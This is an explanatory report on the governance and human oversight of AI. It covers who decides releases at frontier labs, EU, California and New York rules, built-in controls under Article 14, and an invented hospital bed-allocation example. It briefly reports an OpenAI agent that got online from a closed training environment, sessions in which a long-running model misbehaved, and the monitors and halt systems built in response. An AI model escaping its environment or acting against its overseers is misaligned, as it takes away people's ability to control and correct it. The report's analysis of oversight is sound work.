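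OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The exception for an upcoming model avoids duplicate work, but release dates slip and people go on using the old model. A company that relies on this exception should record the date by which it will update the report if the new model has not been released.

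### Measure 8.1 of the EU code of practice

The developers of the most capable models make the largest scaling decisions, and they usually record them differently than a hospital would. Because a general-purpose model has too many uses to assess each one separately, a developer adopts a safety framework that describes dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require, and then reports on individual models. Together these documents cover much of what an impact assessment would.

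The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that covers these developers. Companies may sign the code as a way of complying with the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about five to fifteen companies would be subject to the obligations on systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define four responsibilities for managing that risk. The table shows an arrangement that the code presumes to be sufficient, as long as it is appropriate to the risks of the company's models. "Supervisory board" here means the part of a company's leadership that oversees its executives.

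| Responsibility | What the holder does | Larger companies | Small and medium-sized companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversees how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or a suitable independent body | May be mainly one member of the supervisory board |
| Ownership | Manages the risk and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run research or products, with operational managers below them | No separate rule |
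| Support and monitoring | Supports and checks risk management, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | At least one executive, with no express bar on running research or products |
| Assurance | Assures the supervisory board or independent body that the process is adequate | For example, a head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate | The supervisory board assesses the process periodically |

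The risk owner is the executive whose research or products create the risk. This is sensible because she can change the product, but she may also lose the most from a delay. In larger companies, the code therefore assigns monitoring to an executive who isn't responsible for such research or products. A hospital could do the same by having its chief operating officer, who has an incentive to keep beds full, manage HEROS while a doctor monitors its effects on patients.

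None of the four responsibilities gives anyone the power to release or stop a model. The European Commission code leaves the company to decide whether a model's systemic risk is acceptable. A company could therefore fill every role in the table without making clear whether a launch goes ahead if the chief risk officer objects.

The European Commission's report of 28 October 2026 concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that is where it sees the greatest need for clarification. It interprets the measure by its ordinary wording, by the surrounding law and by its purpose, and notes how the measure reflects good practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it derives priorities for implementation and a detailed checklist for companies. The wording of the measure already suggests several questions that any such check has to cover:

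- Which executive owns the risk from this model, and which research or products does that person run?
- Who monitors the owner's work, and does the monitor have any stake in a quick release?
- Who assures the board that the process works, and can that person reach the board without going through the risk owner?
- Which committee receives the assurance, and what may it do if it is dissatisfied?

A company should add a question of its own about who decides when the owner and the monitor disagree.

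Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. She objects that companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

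This objection is slightly overstated for signatories of the European Commission code. Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and to provide them to the AI Office on request. But they may wait for a request before compiling the information, and they need not make it public. An account compiled a year later can easily leave out the doubts people had at the time, so a dated entry from the day of the decision would be better evidence.

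### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Outside reviewers often begin by checking whether a developer has the right oversight bodies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluator METR, lists internal and external oversight and conditions for halting development among those elements. The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) include an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function, a board committee that oversees all decisions involving risk, and other oversight bodies outside the board. A company can have all of these and still leave outsiders unsure which one prevails in a disagreement.

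Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. In the April 2025 version, "leadership" means the chief executive or someone he designates, who also accepts any remaining risk. If a model reaches a "Critical" capability during development, the framework requires safeguards for the development itself, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

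The board committee can also require further safeguards, up to halting a release that OpenAI's own rules would otherwise permit. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general made this power one of her conditions for not objecting to the company's corporate restructuring.

EU law adds another board. In its governance framework, OpenAI identifies OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its most capable models in the EU and makes that company's directors responsible for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI does not specify whether those directors could stop a release that the American committee had allowed. It also writes that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but does not specify in that sentence who approves it.

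These arrangements may be about to change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team remains. The OpenAI governance framework lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, so readers need to know whether anyone still holds that post.

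Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed with a model. The officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide after staff have reported on the model's capabilities and safeguards and collected comments. Before moving forward, they share the decision, the report and the comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

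Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan, which bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve. If the model has reached a critical capability level, it also can't be generally released until the appropriate body finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

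| | OpenAI | Anthropic (May 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff, after internal and outside comments | Staff, in a response plan and safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a person he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Governance councils |
| Who can block a release | Safety and Security Committee of the board | In effect, either of the two decision-makers | The responsible council |
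| What the board sees | Its committee oversees decisions and can demand further safeguards | The decision, report and comments before the company proceeds | No specific role for Alphabet's board |

Anthropic's 2025 arrangement usefully lets the board see a decision before it takes effect, but the policy gives the board no express veto over a single release. Google's arrangement gives the councils control over releases, though an outsider would not know which individuals voted for one. OpenAI's arrangement has the clearest check from above, but how useful that check is depends on how early the committee learns of a decision.

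### Reviews before public release

A model can do harm before any customer uses it, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and release to outside users. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

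When staff start using a model, it stays inside the company but leaves its isolated research environment and gains access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before the move, OpenAI staff test whether the model behaves as intended and how easily they can monitor it. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold a release.

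According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Because "may" does not establish that the group examines every model, a later reader would need each review record to show whether the group examined that model, what it recommended and who decided. The group has clearer authority over disclosing incidents. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if people disagree, the group decides.

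OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, concerns an even earlier decision, whether to continue training. The company argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. It says it is still working towards full safety cases. This documentation would give the decision to continue training its own entry, whereas an assessment written just before release can only describe it in retrospect.

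OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce who work inside the company, under protocols for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. These assessors could provide some of the external assurance that Measure 8.1 mentions. Providing assurance does not include the power to stop a release, so the record should distinguish an assessor's opinion from the company's decision.

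### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, and how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

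The law does not specify who makes that decision. It does require the developer to review the framework at least once a year and to publish any material modification, with its reasons, within 30 days. OpenAI has included the 30-day limit in its own procedure and also sends material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board.

SB 53 also requires the company to give employees a way to report dangers anonymously. The company must generally share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least every quarter. The directors can then learn about a problem even if the executives who accepted the risk would prefer not to raise it.

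The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies should check whether the amended text keeps the requirement about senior personnel. Even if it does, responsibility for compliance is narrower than the final say, because a compliance officer can ensure that the company follows its framework without having any power over a release that the framework allows.

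### One named person or a committee

The main arguments for giving one person the final say are responsibility and speed. If nine people approve an extension, each can assume that the others checked the difficult part, and it is hard to establish afterwards who was convinced by what. A named medical director knows that she will have to answer to the hospital for the decision. She can also act at once if patients are being sent home too early, whereas a committee that meets monthly would often act too late.

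A committee can bring together knowledge that one person rarely has. Judging HEROS takes some understanding of recovery after surgery, statistics and how nurses work at night. A committee may also be harder to pressure. An executive who wants a quick expansion can press one colleague in an informal conversation, but has more trouble pressing five people who keep minutes. The committee also remains in place when the medical director leaves.

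Measure 8.1 gives oversight to a committee in larger companies, but assigns ownership and monitoring to individual executives. Combining the two seems right for the final say as well. One person should decide after written advice from a group with mixed expertise, and a body above that person should be able to reverse the decision. The record should include the group's advice even when the decision-maker follows it, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the group agreed or said nothing.

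Deciding who should have a veto is harder. If every member of the group has one, the most cautious member controls the system, and patients may lose a tool that works. Without any veto, the group can object indefinitely without effect. Stopping is usually easier to reverse than continuing, so several people can safely have the power to halt HEROS while only one has the power to restart it. Halting some systems, such as one that keeps a machine running, may be dangerous, but if HEROS stops, staff on the recovery wing can go back to manual bed lists.

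### A final-say entry for the hospital

The invented entry below continues the earlier example, in which nurses approve every HEROS allocation. A real record would have names and dates next to the roles.

| Act | Who | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the assessment | HEROS project lead | Date and version |
| Reviews it | Patient safety lead and a senior nurse from another ward | Objections and how the project lead answered them |
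| Accepts the remaining risk | Medical director; deputy medical director in her absence | Reasons, known weaknesses and the conditions that would reopen the decision |
| Extends HEROS to another ward or use, or reduces human approval | Medical director, after written advice from the safety group | The evidence, the advice and any dissent |
| Halts HEROS | Bed manager; night site manager from 18:00 and at weekends | Time and reason; no prior permission needed |
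| Restarts HEROS | Medical director or her deputy | What staff found and what they changed |
| Oversees these decisions | Quality committee of the hospital's board | Every extension at least two weeks before it starts; every halt and every case of overruled advice within a week |

The safety group consists of the bed manager, the patient safety lead, a senior nurse and a data analyst. The chief operating officer may propose an extension but has no vote on it, because the hospital judges him partly on how many beds are full. The quality committee can reverse any decision in the table except a halt. Only the medical director or her deputy can end a halt, and only after reading the findings.

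Suppose a second ward, for older patients recovering from hip surgery, asks for HEROS. These patients may be medically ready to leave but have to wait until someone can care for them at home, so good results on the first ward are weak evidence for the second. The hospital first asks the software company to confirm in writing that the new ward falls within the intended use. It then runs HEROS for eight weeks without showing the predictions to ward staff, and the analyst then compares the predictions with the actual stays.

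With ten admissions a day, the trial covers 560 patients. At best, HEROS will not underestimate any of their stays by two days or more. Even then, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/560, or roughly one patient in 190, because the upper limit after *n* independent cases without an error is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. If only 56 of the patients were emergency admissions, the limit for them is 3/56, or about one in 19. The trial may therefore justify using HEROS for scheduled patients on the new ward while leaving emergency patients on the manual list.

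For an extension, the medical director needs accurate predictions and the first ward's records of overrides, early discharges and readmissions, with separate figures for emergency patients and for patients from low-income backgrounds. She also needs the name of the overseer on the new ward, the hours of cover, and confirmation that nurses there have time to compare each prediction with the patient's file. If the bed manager will oversee both wards, the group has to check that she can still complete her weekly review.

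If the medical director agrees, her permission covers only scheduled patients on that one ward and requires a nurse to approve each allocation. It expires after three months unless she renews it based on the ward's own results. Adding emergency patients or removing the nurse's approval would need a new decision.

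## Which controls they require inside the system

The medical director can limit her permission to scheduled patients only if HEROS can exclude emergency patients. She can require a nurse's approval only if the software holds each allocation until a nurse confirms it. Without these functions, she has to rely on busy ward staff to follow her conditions.

An impact assessment should cover the controls built into the system. Eight matter for most systems: displays of confidence and limits, alerts, approval before action, override, permission restrictions, halt, return to an earlier version, and logs. For each control, the assessment should record where it is, who may use it, how long it takes to work, and when someone last tested it.

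### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets out what overseers must be able to do and leaves the design of the controls to the provider. Its third paragraph requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider has to build them into the system only "when technically feasible". In the European Commission's consolidated text, the fourth paragraph lists five abilities that overseers must have. The last column below is an interpretation, because the Act names few specific controls.

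| Point | What overseers must be able to do | Controls that would help |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Display of limits, alerts, logs |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Display of confidence, design of the approval screen |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Display of confidence, with an explanation of what it means |
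| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approval, override |
| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state | Restriction of permissions, halt |

The provider must enable what is listed in points (a) to (e) only "as appropriate and proportionate", so two systems in the same legal category may have quite different controls. The list does not include returning to an earlier version, although that may be the quickest remedy for a bad update. An assessor who checks only those points could easily overlook it.

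The assessment should also address the phrase "when technically feasible". If the software company decides it cannot build in a control, the hospital's staff have to make up for the missing control. The hospital should ask the company why it couldn't build the control, copy the answer into its assessment, and record what the staff will do instead.

### European and ISO standards

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a system must halt or how it should display uncertainty. Technical standards could settle these details. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been working on a standard for logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1. The international bodies ISO and IEC are separately developing guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. Both documents were still drafts in 2025, so an assessment that cites either should give the version and date.

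Once the Commission lists a finished European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO guidance does not create that presumption by itself. A provider that designs its controls without a listed standard must show by other means that they satisfy Article 14, and test results from real overseers would be good evidence.

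In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has written more than thirty pages of guidance on Article 14, but companies still have a lot of room for interpretation. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains exactly how companies should comply. She overstates the point a little, since the five abilities give designers something to work from. However, they contain no numbers that an inspector could check.

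### Confidence, limits and alerts

A prediction of five days looks the same on screen whether the model learned from thousands of similar patients or from three. If HEROS displays "four to nine days", the nurse has a reason to open the patient's file. She is the main user of this control, and she is unlikely to consult the manual during a night shift, so the range should appear next to the prediction, along with any known limit that applies to the patient, such as the weaker results for emergency admissions.

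The assessment should record what the range means and whether anyone has checked it. If the software company describes it as a 90% range, about nine in ten actual stays should fall inside it. If only seven in ten do, the display makes nurses overconfident, and the hospital might be better off without it. For this control, the time to take effect is the age of the information, since a range that HEROS calculates overnight does not reflect a complication at noon.

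HEROS might send an alert for low confidence, a gap in the predictions or a sudden rise in overrides. The record should include the condition that triggers the alert, who receives it, whether it arrives by pager or email, and who gets it next if the first recipient doesn't respond. It should also include the alert's rates of false alarms and missed problems.

For example, a wing that admits forty patients a day receives 1,200 predictions in a thirty-day month. If 60 are badly wrong, and the alert fires for 80% of those and 10% of the rest, staff get 48 correct alerts and 114 false ones. About seven in ten alerts are false, and 12 bad predictions trigger no alert. The claim that "the alert detects 80% of serious errors" would be true, but nurses who read it would not know to expect that most alerts are false.

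### Approval and override

Whether approval is an effective control depends on the software's settings. Some software goes ahead if nobody responds within a certain time, which means staff are supervising it rather than approving its actions. A button that confirms all forty allocations at once also lets staff approve them without reviewing each one. The assessment should therefore record any time limit, whether staff can approve in bulk, and whether the nurse can confirm an allocation before the patient's file has opened.

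Article 14(5) requires stricter approval for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces in camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each of them accepts one false match in ten and their errors are independent, both will accept only about one false match in a hundred. Much of that benefit disappears if the second person can see that the first has agreed. The assessment should record whether the screen hides the first person's answer from the second.

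The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. An authority that relies on this exception should name that law in its assessment and describe the check it uses instead.

When a nurse overrides HEROS by changing its prediction from three days to five, the correction takes effect only once it reaches the other software that uses the prediction. If the bed plan updates on the hour, an override at 9:05 does not reach the plan until 10:00, and a colleague may promise the bed to someone else before then. The assessment should record this delay and the point after which staff cannot reverse an allocation without moving another patient.

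Staff also need to be able to override the system without being penalised. McClune argues that current systems penalise those who do. A hospital can check its own software for this by comparing the effort each choice takes. If confirming needs one click and overriding needs a form with ten fields, tired nurses will confirm more often. A short menu of reasons would be enough for the bed manager's weekly review.

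### Permissions, halt and return to an earlier version

Permissions determine which data a system can read and which actions it can take. HEROS might be able to read patient records but not change them, and to propose an allocation but not notify the patient's family. Restricting permissions works even when nobody is watching the system. An administrator usually changes the permissions, but someone responsible for patients should decide on the change. The assessment should list the permissions, say who may widen them, and give the date when someone last tried a forbidden action and confirmed that it failed.

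A halt stops the whole system or one running task. Article 14 requires the system to stop "in a safe state", and what counts as safe is different for each system. HEROS is in a safe state if existing allocations remain visible, no new ones appear and staff go back to manual bed lists. A halt that also blanked the screen would leave the ward without a list of who was in which bed. The assessment should record what keeps running after a halt. It should also record whether the button stops one wing or the entire hospital, since a night manager may hesitate to press it if she doesn't know.

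A fail-safe takes effect automatically when something breaks. The US memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to have fail-safe mechanisms that reduce the risk of significant harm, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal commentary website. Agencies must also have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that is not performing at an appropriate level. For HEROS, a suitable fail-safe would replace the prediction with "no prediction" whenever the connection to the patient records failed. Without it, the screen might keep showing yesterday's figure for a patient who had deteriorated overnight.

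If an update makes the predictions worse, the quickest repair may be to reinstall the previous version. When the software company hosts HEROS on its own servers, the hospital has to ask the company to do this. The assessment should state who may make the request, how many earlier versions the company keeps, how long the change takes and whether the old version still works with the current patient records. Staff also need logs to correct allocations that the faulty version has already made, since reinstalling the old version does not change them.

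### Logs and the deployer's duties under Article 26

For each allocation, a useful HEROS log would record the prediction and its range, the software version, when the nurse opened the screen, what she decided, and when she decided it. The software version is easy to leave out and very hard to reconstruct later, but with it in the log, the bed manager could find every patient whose allocation came from a faulty update.

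Article 26(6) of the AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires deployers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a hospital whose logs are on the software company's servers may have no logs that it must keep. The hospital should secure access to them in the contract and record where they are.

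Six months may also be too short. If the hospital reviews its assessment once a year, the logs for the first half of that year could already be gone. Keeping them for fifteen months would cover the full year and leave time for the analysis. But the logs contain health data, so the hospital has to check that data protection law permits the longer period.

Besides keeping logs, the deployer must monitor the system according to the instructions for use. If it has to suspend the system because of a risk, it must inform the provider, the distributor and the authority without undue delay, according to a summary by Taylor Wessing, another law firm. If the deployer finds a serious incident and cannot reach the provider, it must itself follow the Act's serious-incident reporting rules in Article 73. The assessment should therefore include phone numbers that are staffed at night.

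Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law. This avoids duplicate work, but a different department may then hold the monitoring records, and the impact assessment should record which one.

A ward can suspend HEROS under Article 26 without a stop button by ignoring its predictions and returning to manual lists, even if the software is still running. The assessment should record this as the fallback if a halt fails, along with where staff can find the blank lists.

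### How many decisions go through before a stop

The time on the stop button is only part of the delay. Someone first has to notice the problem, and then someone with authority has to decide to stop. For a system that works at a steady rate, the number of decisions it makes in the meantime is:

decisions before the stop = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose a hospital group runs HEROS on 24 wings, each of which admits forty patients a day. That makes 960 allocations a day, or 40 an hour if admissions are spread evenly. The group has moved from approval to alert-only, so no nurse checks them. One day a faulty update makes the predicted stays too short. Staff notice after three hours, spend 30 minutes reaching the person who may halt the system, and then wait 35 seconds for the halt:

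40 × (3 + 0.5 + 35/3600) ≈ 140

About 120 of these allocations go through before anyone notices, 20 more during the decision, and fewer than one during the halt itself. The following variations change one thing at a time.

| Situation | Allocations before the stop |
|---|---|
| The original case | 140 |
| The halt is instant | 140 |
| The person who notices may halt the system, and decides in two minutes | 122 |
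| Staff notice after 30 minutes | 40 |
| The fault begins on Friday at 18:00 and the overseer notices on Monday at 8:00 | 2,500 |

An assessment that records only that the stop button takes 35 seconds therefore gives very little indication of how many patients a fault would affect. The hospital should record how long it takes to detect a fault, to decide to stop the system, and to stop it. It can estimate the detection time by planting a fault in a test copy and waiting for somebody to report it, and it should repeat this at a weekend. The software company can measure only the stopping time, because detection and decision depend on the hospital's staff.

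Stopping an AI system can take longer than detecting a problem. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that when an OpenAI agent got online from a closed training environment in September, a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours.

The formula counts all decisions, not only the harmful ones, because nobody knows in advance which will be harmful. If one in ten of the 140 allocations would send a patient home too early, 14 patients are in danger, but staff have to recheck all 140. The formula also assumes that a halt cancels any allocations still in a queue, and the hospital should test whether it does.

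### Controls for AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account. An agent version of HEROS might read the patient's file, message the next ward, order transport and update the bed plan. If that takes twelve steps for each of forty patients a day, approving every step would mean 480 daily approvals, too many for anyone to review carefully. It makes more sense to require approval before steps that are hard to undo, such as giving away a bed, and to restrict what the agent can do between approvals.

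Singapore was the first country to publish a governance framework specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the framework on 22 January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Mode AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes it as intended for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The framework is best-practice guidance rather than law.

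Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the framework's four dimensions, and each has an obvious place in an assessment:

- **Assessing and bounding the risks upfront.** The list of tools and data the agent may use, and the tasks it may not take on.
- **Making humans meaningfully accountable.** The steps that need approval, and the people who may give it.
- **Implementing technical controls and processes.** Alerts, halt, logs and the results of tests.
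- **Enabling end-user responsibility.** What the nurses learn about the agent's limits, and how they report a problem.

Putting limits first is sensible for agents. A person who watches an agent sees one step at a time, and steps that are each harmless may together lead to something she would never have approved. OpenAI met this problem when its staff used a long-running model internally, and the company paused access to the model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the monitor the company then built, which reviews each session as a whole. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and may let the model continue.

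OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones low-severity. This is a good test that a hospital could copy with its own past errors, though it reveals little about new kinds of failure. Letting the user decide whether to resume is less reassuring, because the user is often the person who most wants the task finished. For agents that could do serious damage, the assessment should name someone else to make that decision.

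OpenAI has also built a central system, introduced in *Control Room* (November 2026), that tracks its research workloads and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company repeated the figure in its 18 November statement on frontier risk. The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the instruction, so they cover only the last term of the formula, not the time to notice or decide.

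Two features of the design are worth copying. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the halt acts on the computers that generate the model's output, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The design is also fail-safe, because frontier research models stop producing output if Control Room itself becomes unavailable. Halts are delayed because the system stores each permission to run for a short time before checking it again, and OpenAI is working to reduce this delay to zero.

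A large group of agents can do a lot in even 35 seconds. According to the same report, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on a mathematical problem. If each agent took one action a minute, they would take about 5,800 actions in 35 seconds. They would take 150,000 during a detection time of 15 minutes, so detection would still be the larger problem. Detection also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as the models it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

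Control Room covers OpenAI's own research, so a hospital whose software relies on an OpenAI model should not assume that anyone would use Control Room to stop a faulty bed agent. The hospital needs its own way to stop the agent. Stopping the output does not recall messages that the agent has already sent.

### Testing the controls with their users

A control that works in the developer's office can fail on the ward because nobody can find it. Microsoft's standard addresses this problem in requirements A5.2 to A5.7, following A5.1, which covers who is responsible.

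Under A5.2, the team identifies what each of those people needs to carry out their oversight duties. This may be a part of the screen, a feature, an alert, a report or training material. These people must be able to understand the intended uses, how to operate the system, how to interpret its behaviour, when and how to override or interrupt it, and how to stay aware of automation bias. The team then documents which design elements support each oversight function. For the HEROS halt, the entry might list the button on the bed office computer, the message that confirms the halt, and a one-page instruction sheet.

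Under A5.3, the team builds these elements where it can. If another company designs the screen, Microsoft gives that company guidance instead. A5.4 requires the team to define how it will test whether people can carry out each function "in realistic conditions of system use", and how it will measure success. Microsoft recommends that user researchers design the tests. A5.5 to A5.7 cover the release criteria, the tests themselves and the plan for managing any gap.

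Realistic conditions for HEROS would include a night shift, a ringing phone and a nurse who has never met the developers. The team might ask twenty site managers to halt the system for one wing after a simulated alert, and require all of them to succeed within two minutes. Even if all twenty succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15%, by the 3/*n* rule that the hospital used for its trial. A test of this size can reveal a badly placed button, but it can't establish that the halt almost always works.

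The requirements have two gaps. Only A5.1 requires teams to record their answer on the assessment form. Teams must also document the design elements and test results, but they can do so in another file, so a reader of the assessment may learn who oversees HEROS without learning whether they can stop it. Microsoft makes teams decide how often to repeat their tests of fitness for purpose, but it has no such rule for tests of human oversight. A team may therefore test oversight only before release, even if the screen changes several times afterward. A hospital can solve both problems by recording each control in the assessment with the date and result of its latest test.

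When another company is responsible for the screen or for oversight, it may also be responsible for the tests. The hospital should ask its supplier who tested the halt, with whom and on which version, because a statement that the supplier followed the guidance is not a test result.

### The controls on the second ward

The invented record below covers the ward for older hip patients, a month after the medical director allowed HEROS there for scheduled patients only.

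| Control | Where it is | Who may use it | Time to take effect | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence range and known limits | Beside each prediction | Senior nurse | Recalculated every hour | 3 November: 44 of 50 stays fell within the 90% range |
| Alerts | Pager and ward screen | Senior nurse responds; administrator changes settings with the bed manager's agreement | One minute; goes to the bed manager or night site manager after ten | 10 November: passed |
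| Approval | Bed allocation screen | Senior nurse | Allocation waits with no time limit; no bulk approval | 10 November: passed |
| Override | Bed allocation screen | Senior nurse | Up to 15 minutes to reach the bed plan | 10 November: passed |
| Permissions | Administrator's console | System administrator, with the bed manager's agreement; adding emergency patients needs the medical director | Five minutes | 12 October: HEROS produced no predictions for emergency patients |
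| Halt | Bed office computer | Bed manager; night site manager from 18:00 and at weekends | Two minutes | 17 November, by day: passed; never at night |
| Return to an earlier version | Software company's servers | Company's support team, at the administrator's request | Four hours on weekdays | Never |
| Logs | Software company's servers, with a daily copy to the hospital | Bed manager and data analyst | Next morning | 2 November: software version missing from 6 of 50 entries |

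The hospital should add its detection time below the table. Nurses may catch a single bad prediction within minutes, but the bed manager looks for patterns only once a week. At ten admissions a day, a fault that nurses cannot recognise in individual cases could affect 70 patients before her next review.

The halt is the most urgent item to fix. The bed office is locked at night, so the night site manager would have to fetch a key from the porter's desk to reach the only computer with the button. The two minutes in the table do not include fetching the key. A second button on her own computer would solve the problem, and the hospital should test it on a night shift before the medical director decides whether to renew her permission.

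## Theory of what an overseer needs in order to make a difference

An assessment that recorded only the night site manager's job title and duty would omit the locked door between her and the halt button. Researchers in law, psychology, philosophy and computer science have tried to work out what else must be true of an overseer for her presence to make anyone safer.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

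In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues start from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They define an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

An overseer has causal power if she can change the system or its effects enough to avert the harm. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give her influence, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores what she does. A nurse has a pseudo-option if she corrects a prediction but the correction never reaches the bed plan. An unattractive option is still a real one, so a button that would halt HEROS in the entire hospital counts, even if staff are reluctant to press it.

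Epistemic access means the overseer knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which of her actions would prevent it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the system's output, but Sterz and colleagues point out that it does not mention the input. If HEROS uses another patient's history, a nurse who interprets the predicted range correctly will still be misled unless the screen shows which records the software used.

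Self-control means that an overseer can decide on an action and follow through with it. Boredom or severe lack of sleep can take this ability away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Self-control therefore depends partly on how the employer designs the job.

An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests. A bed manager who is judged on how many beds are full, as the chief operating officer is, has a reason not to override short predictions. The AI Act does little to address this because it regulates conduct, not motives. Requiring overseers to explain their decisions may help, but requiring explanations only for overrides discourages overriding, just as a long override form would. *Design Considerations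 for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the work motivating but acknowledges that this may not stop people who have conflicting interests.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately left open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient" under their definition, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. But a hospital could then declare any amount sufficient, so its assessment should give evidence that each condition is met. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in software development, suggests several useful measures, including how many planted faults reviewers catch without help. Another is how their override rate compares with the machine's known error rate, which can reveal reviewers who never override a machine known to make errors and so are not really reviewing it.

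| Condition | Entry in the assessment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Each action the overseer can take, and how long it takes to work | A test by that person, on her usual shift |
| Epistemic access | The inputs, limits and past errors she can see, and her training | Share of planted errors she recognises |
| Self-control | Cases per shift, hours, breaks and other duties | Review times and catch rates early and late in the shift |
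| Fitting intentions | Her performance targets, and what an override costs her | Override rate compared with the system's error rate; any complaints about pressure |

### The moral crumple zone

According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to a risk is morally responsible for dealing with it. An overseer who lacks any of these is not responsible for it, regardless of her job description.

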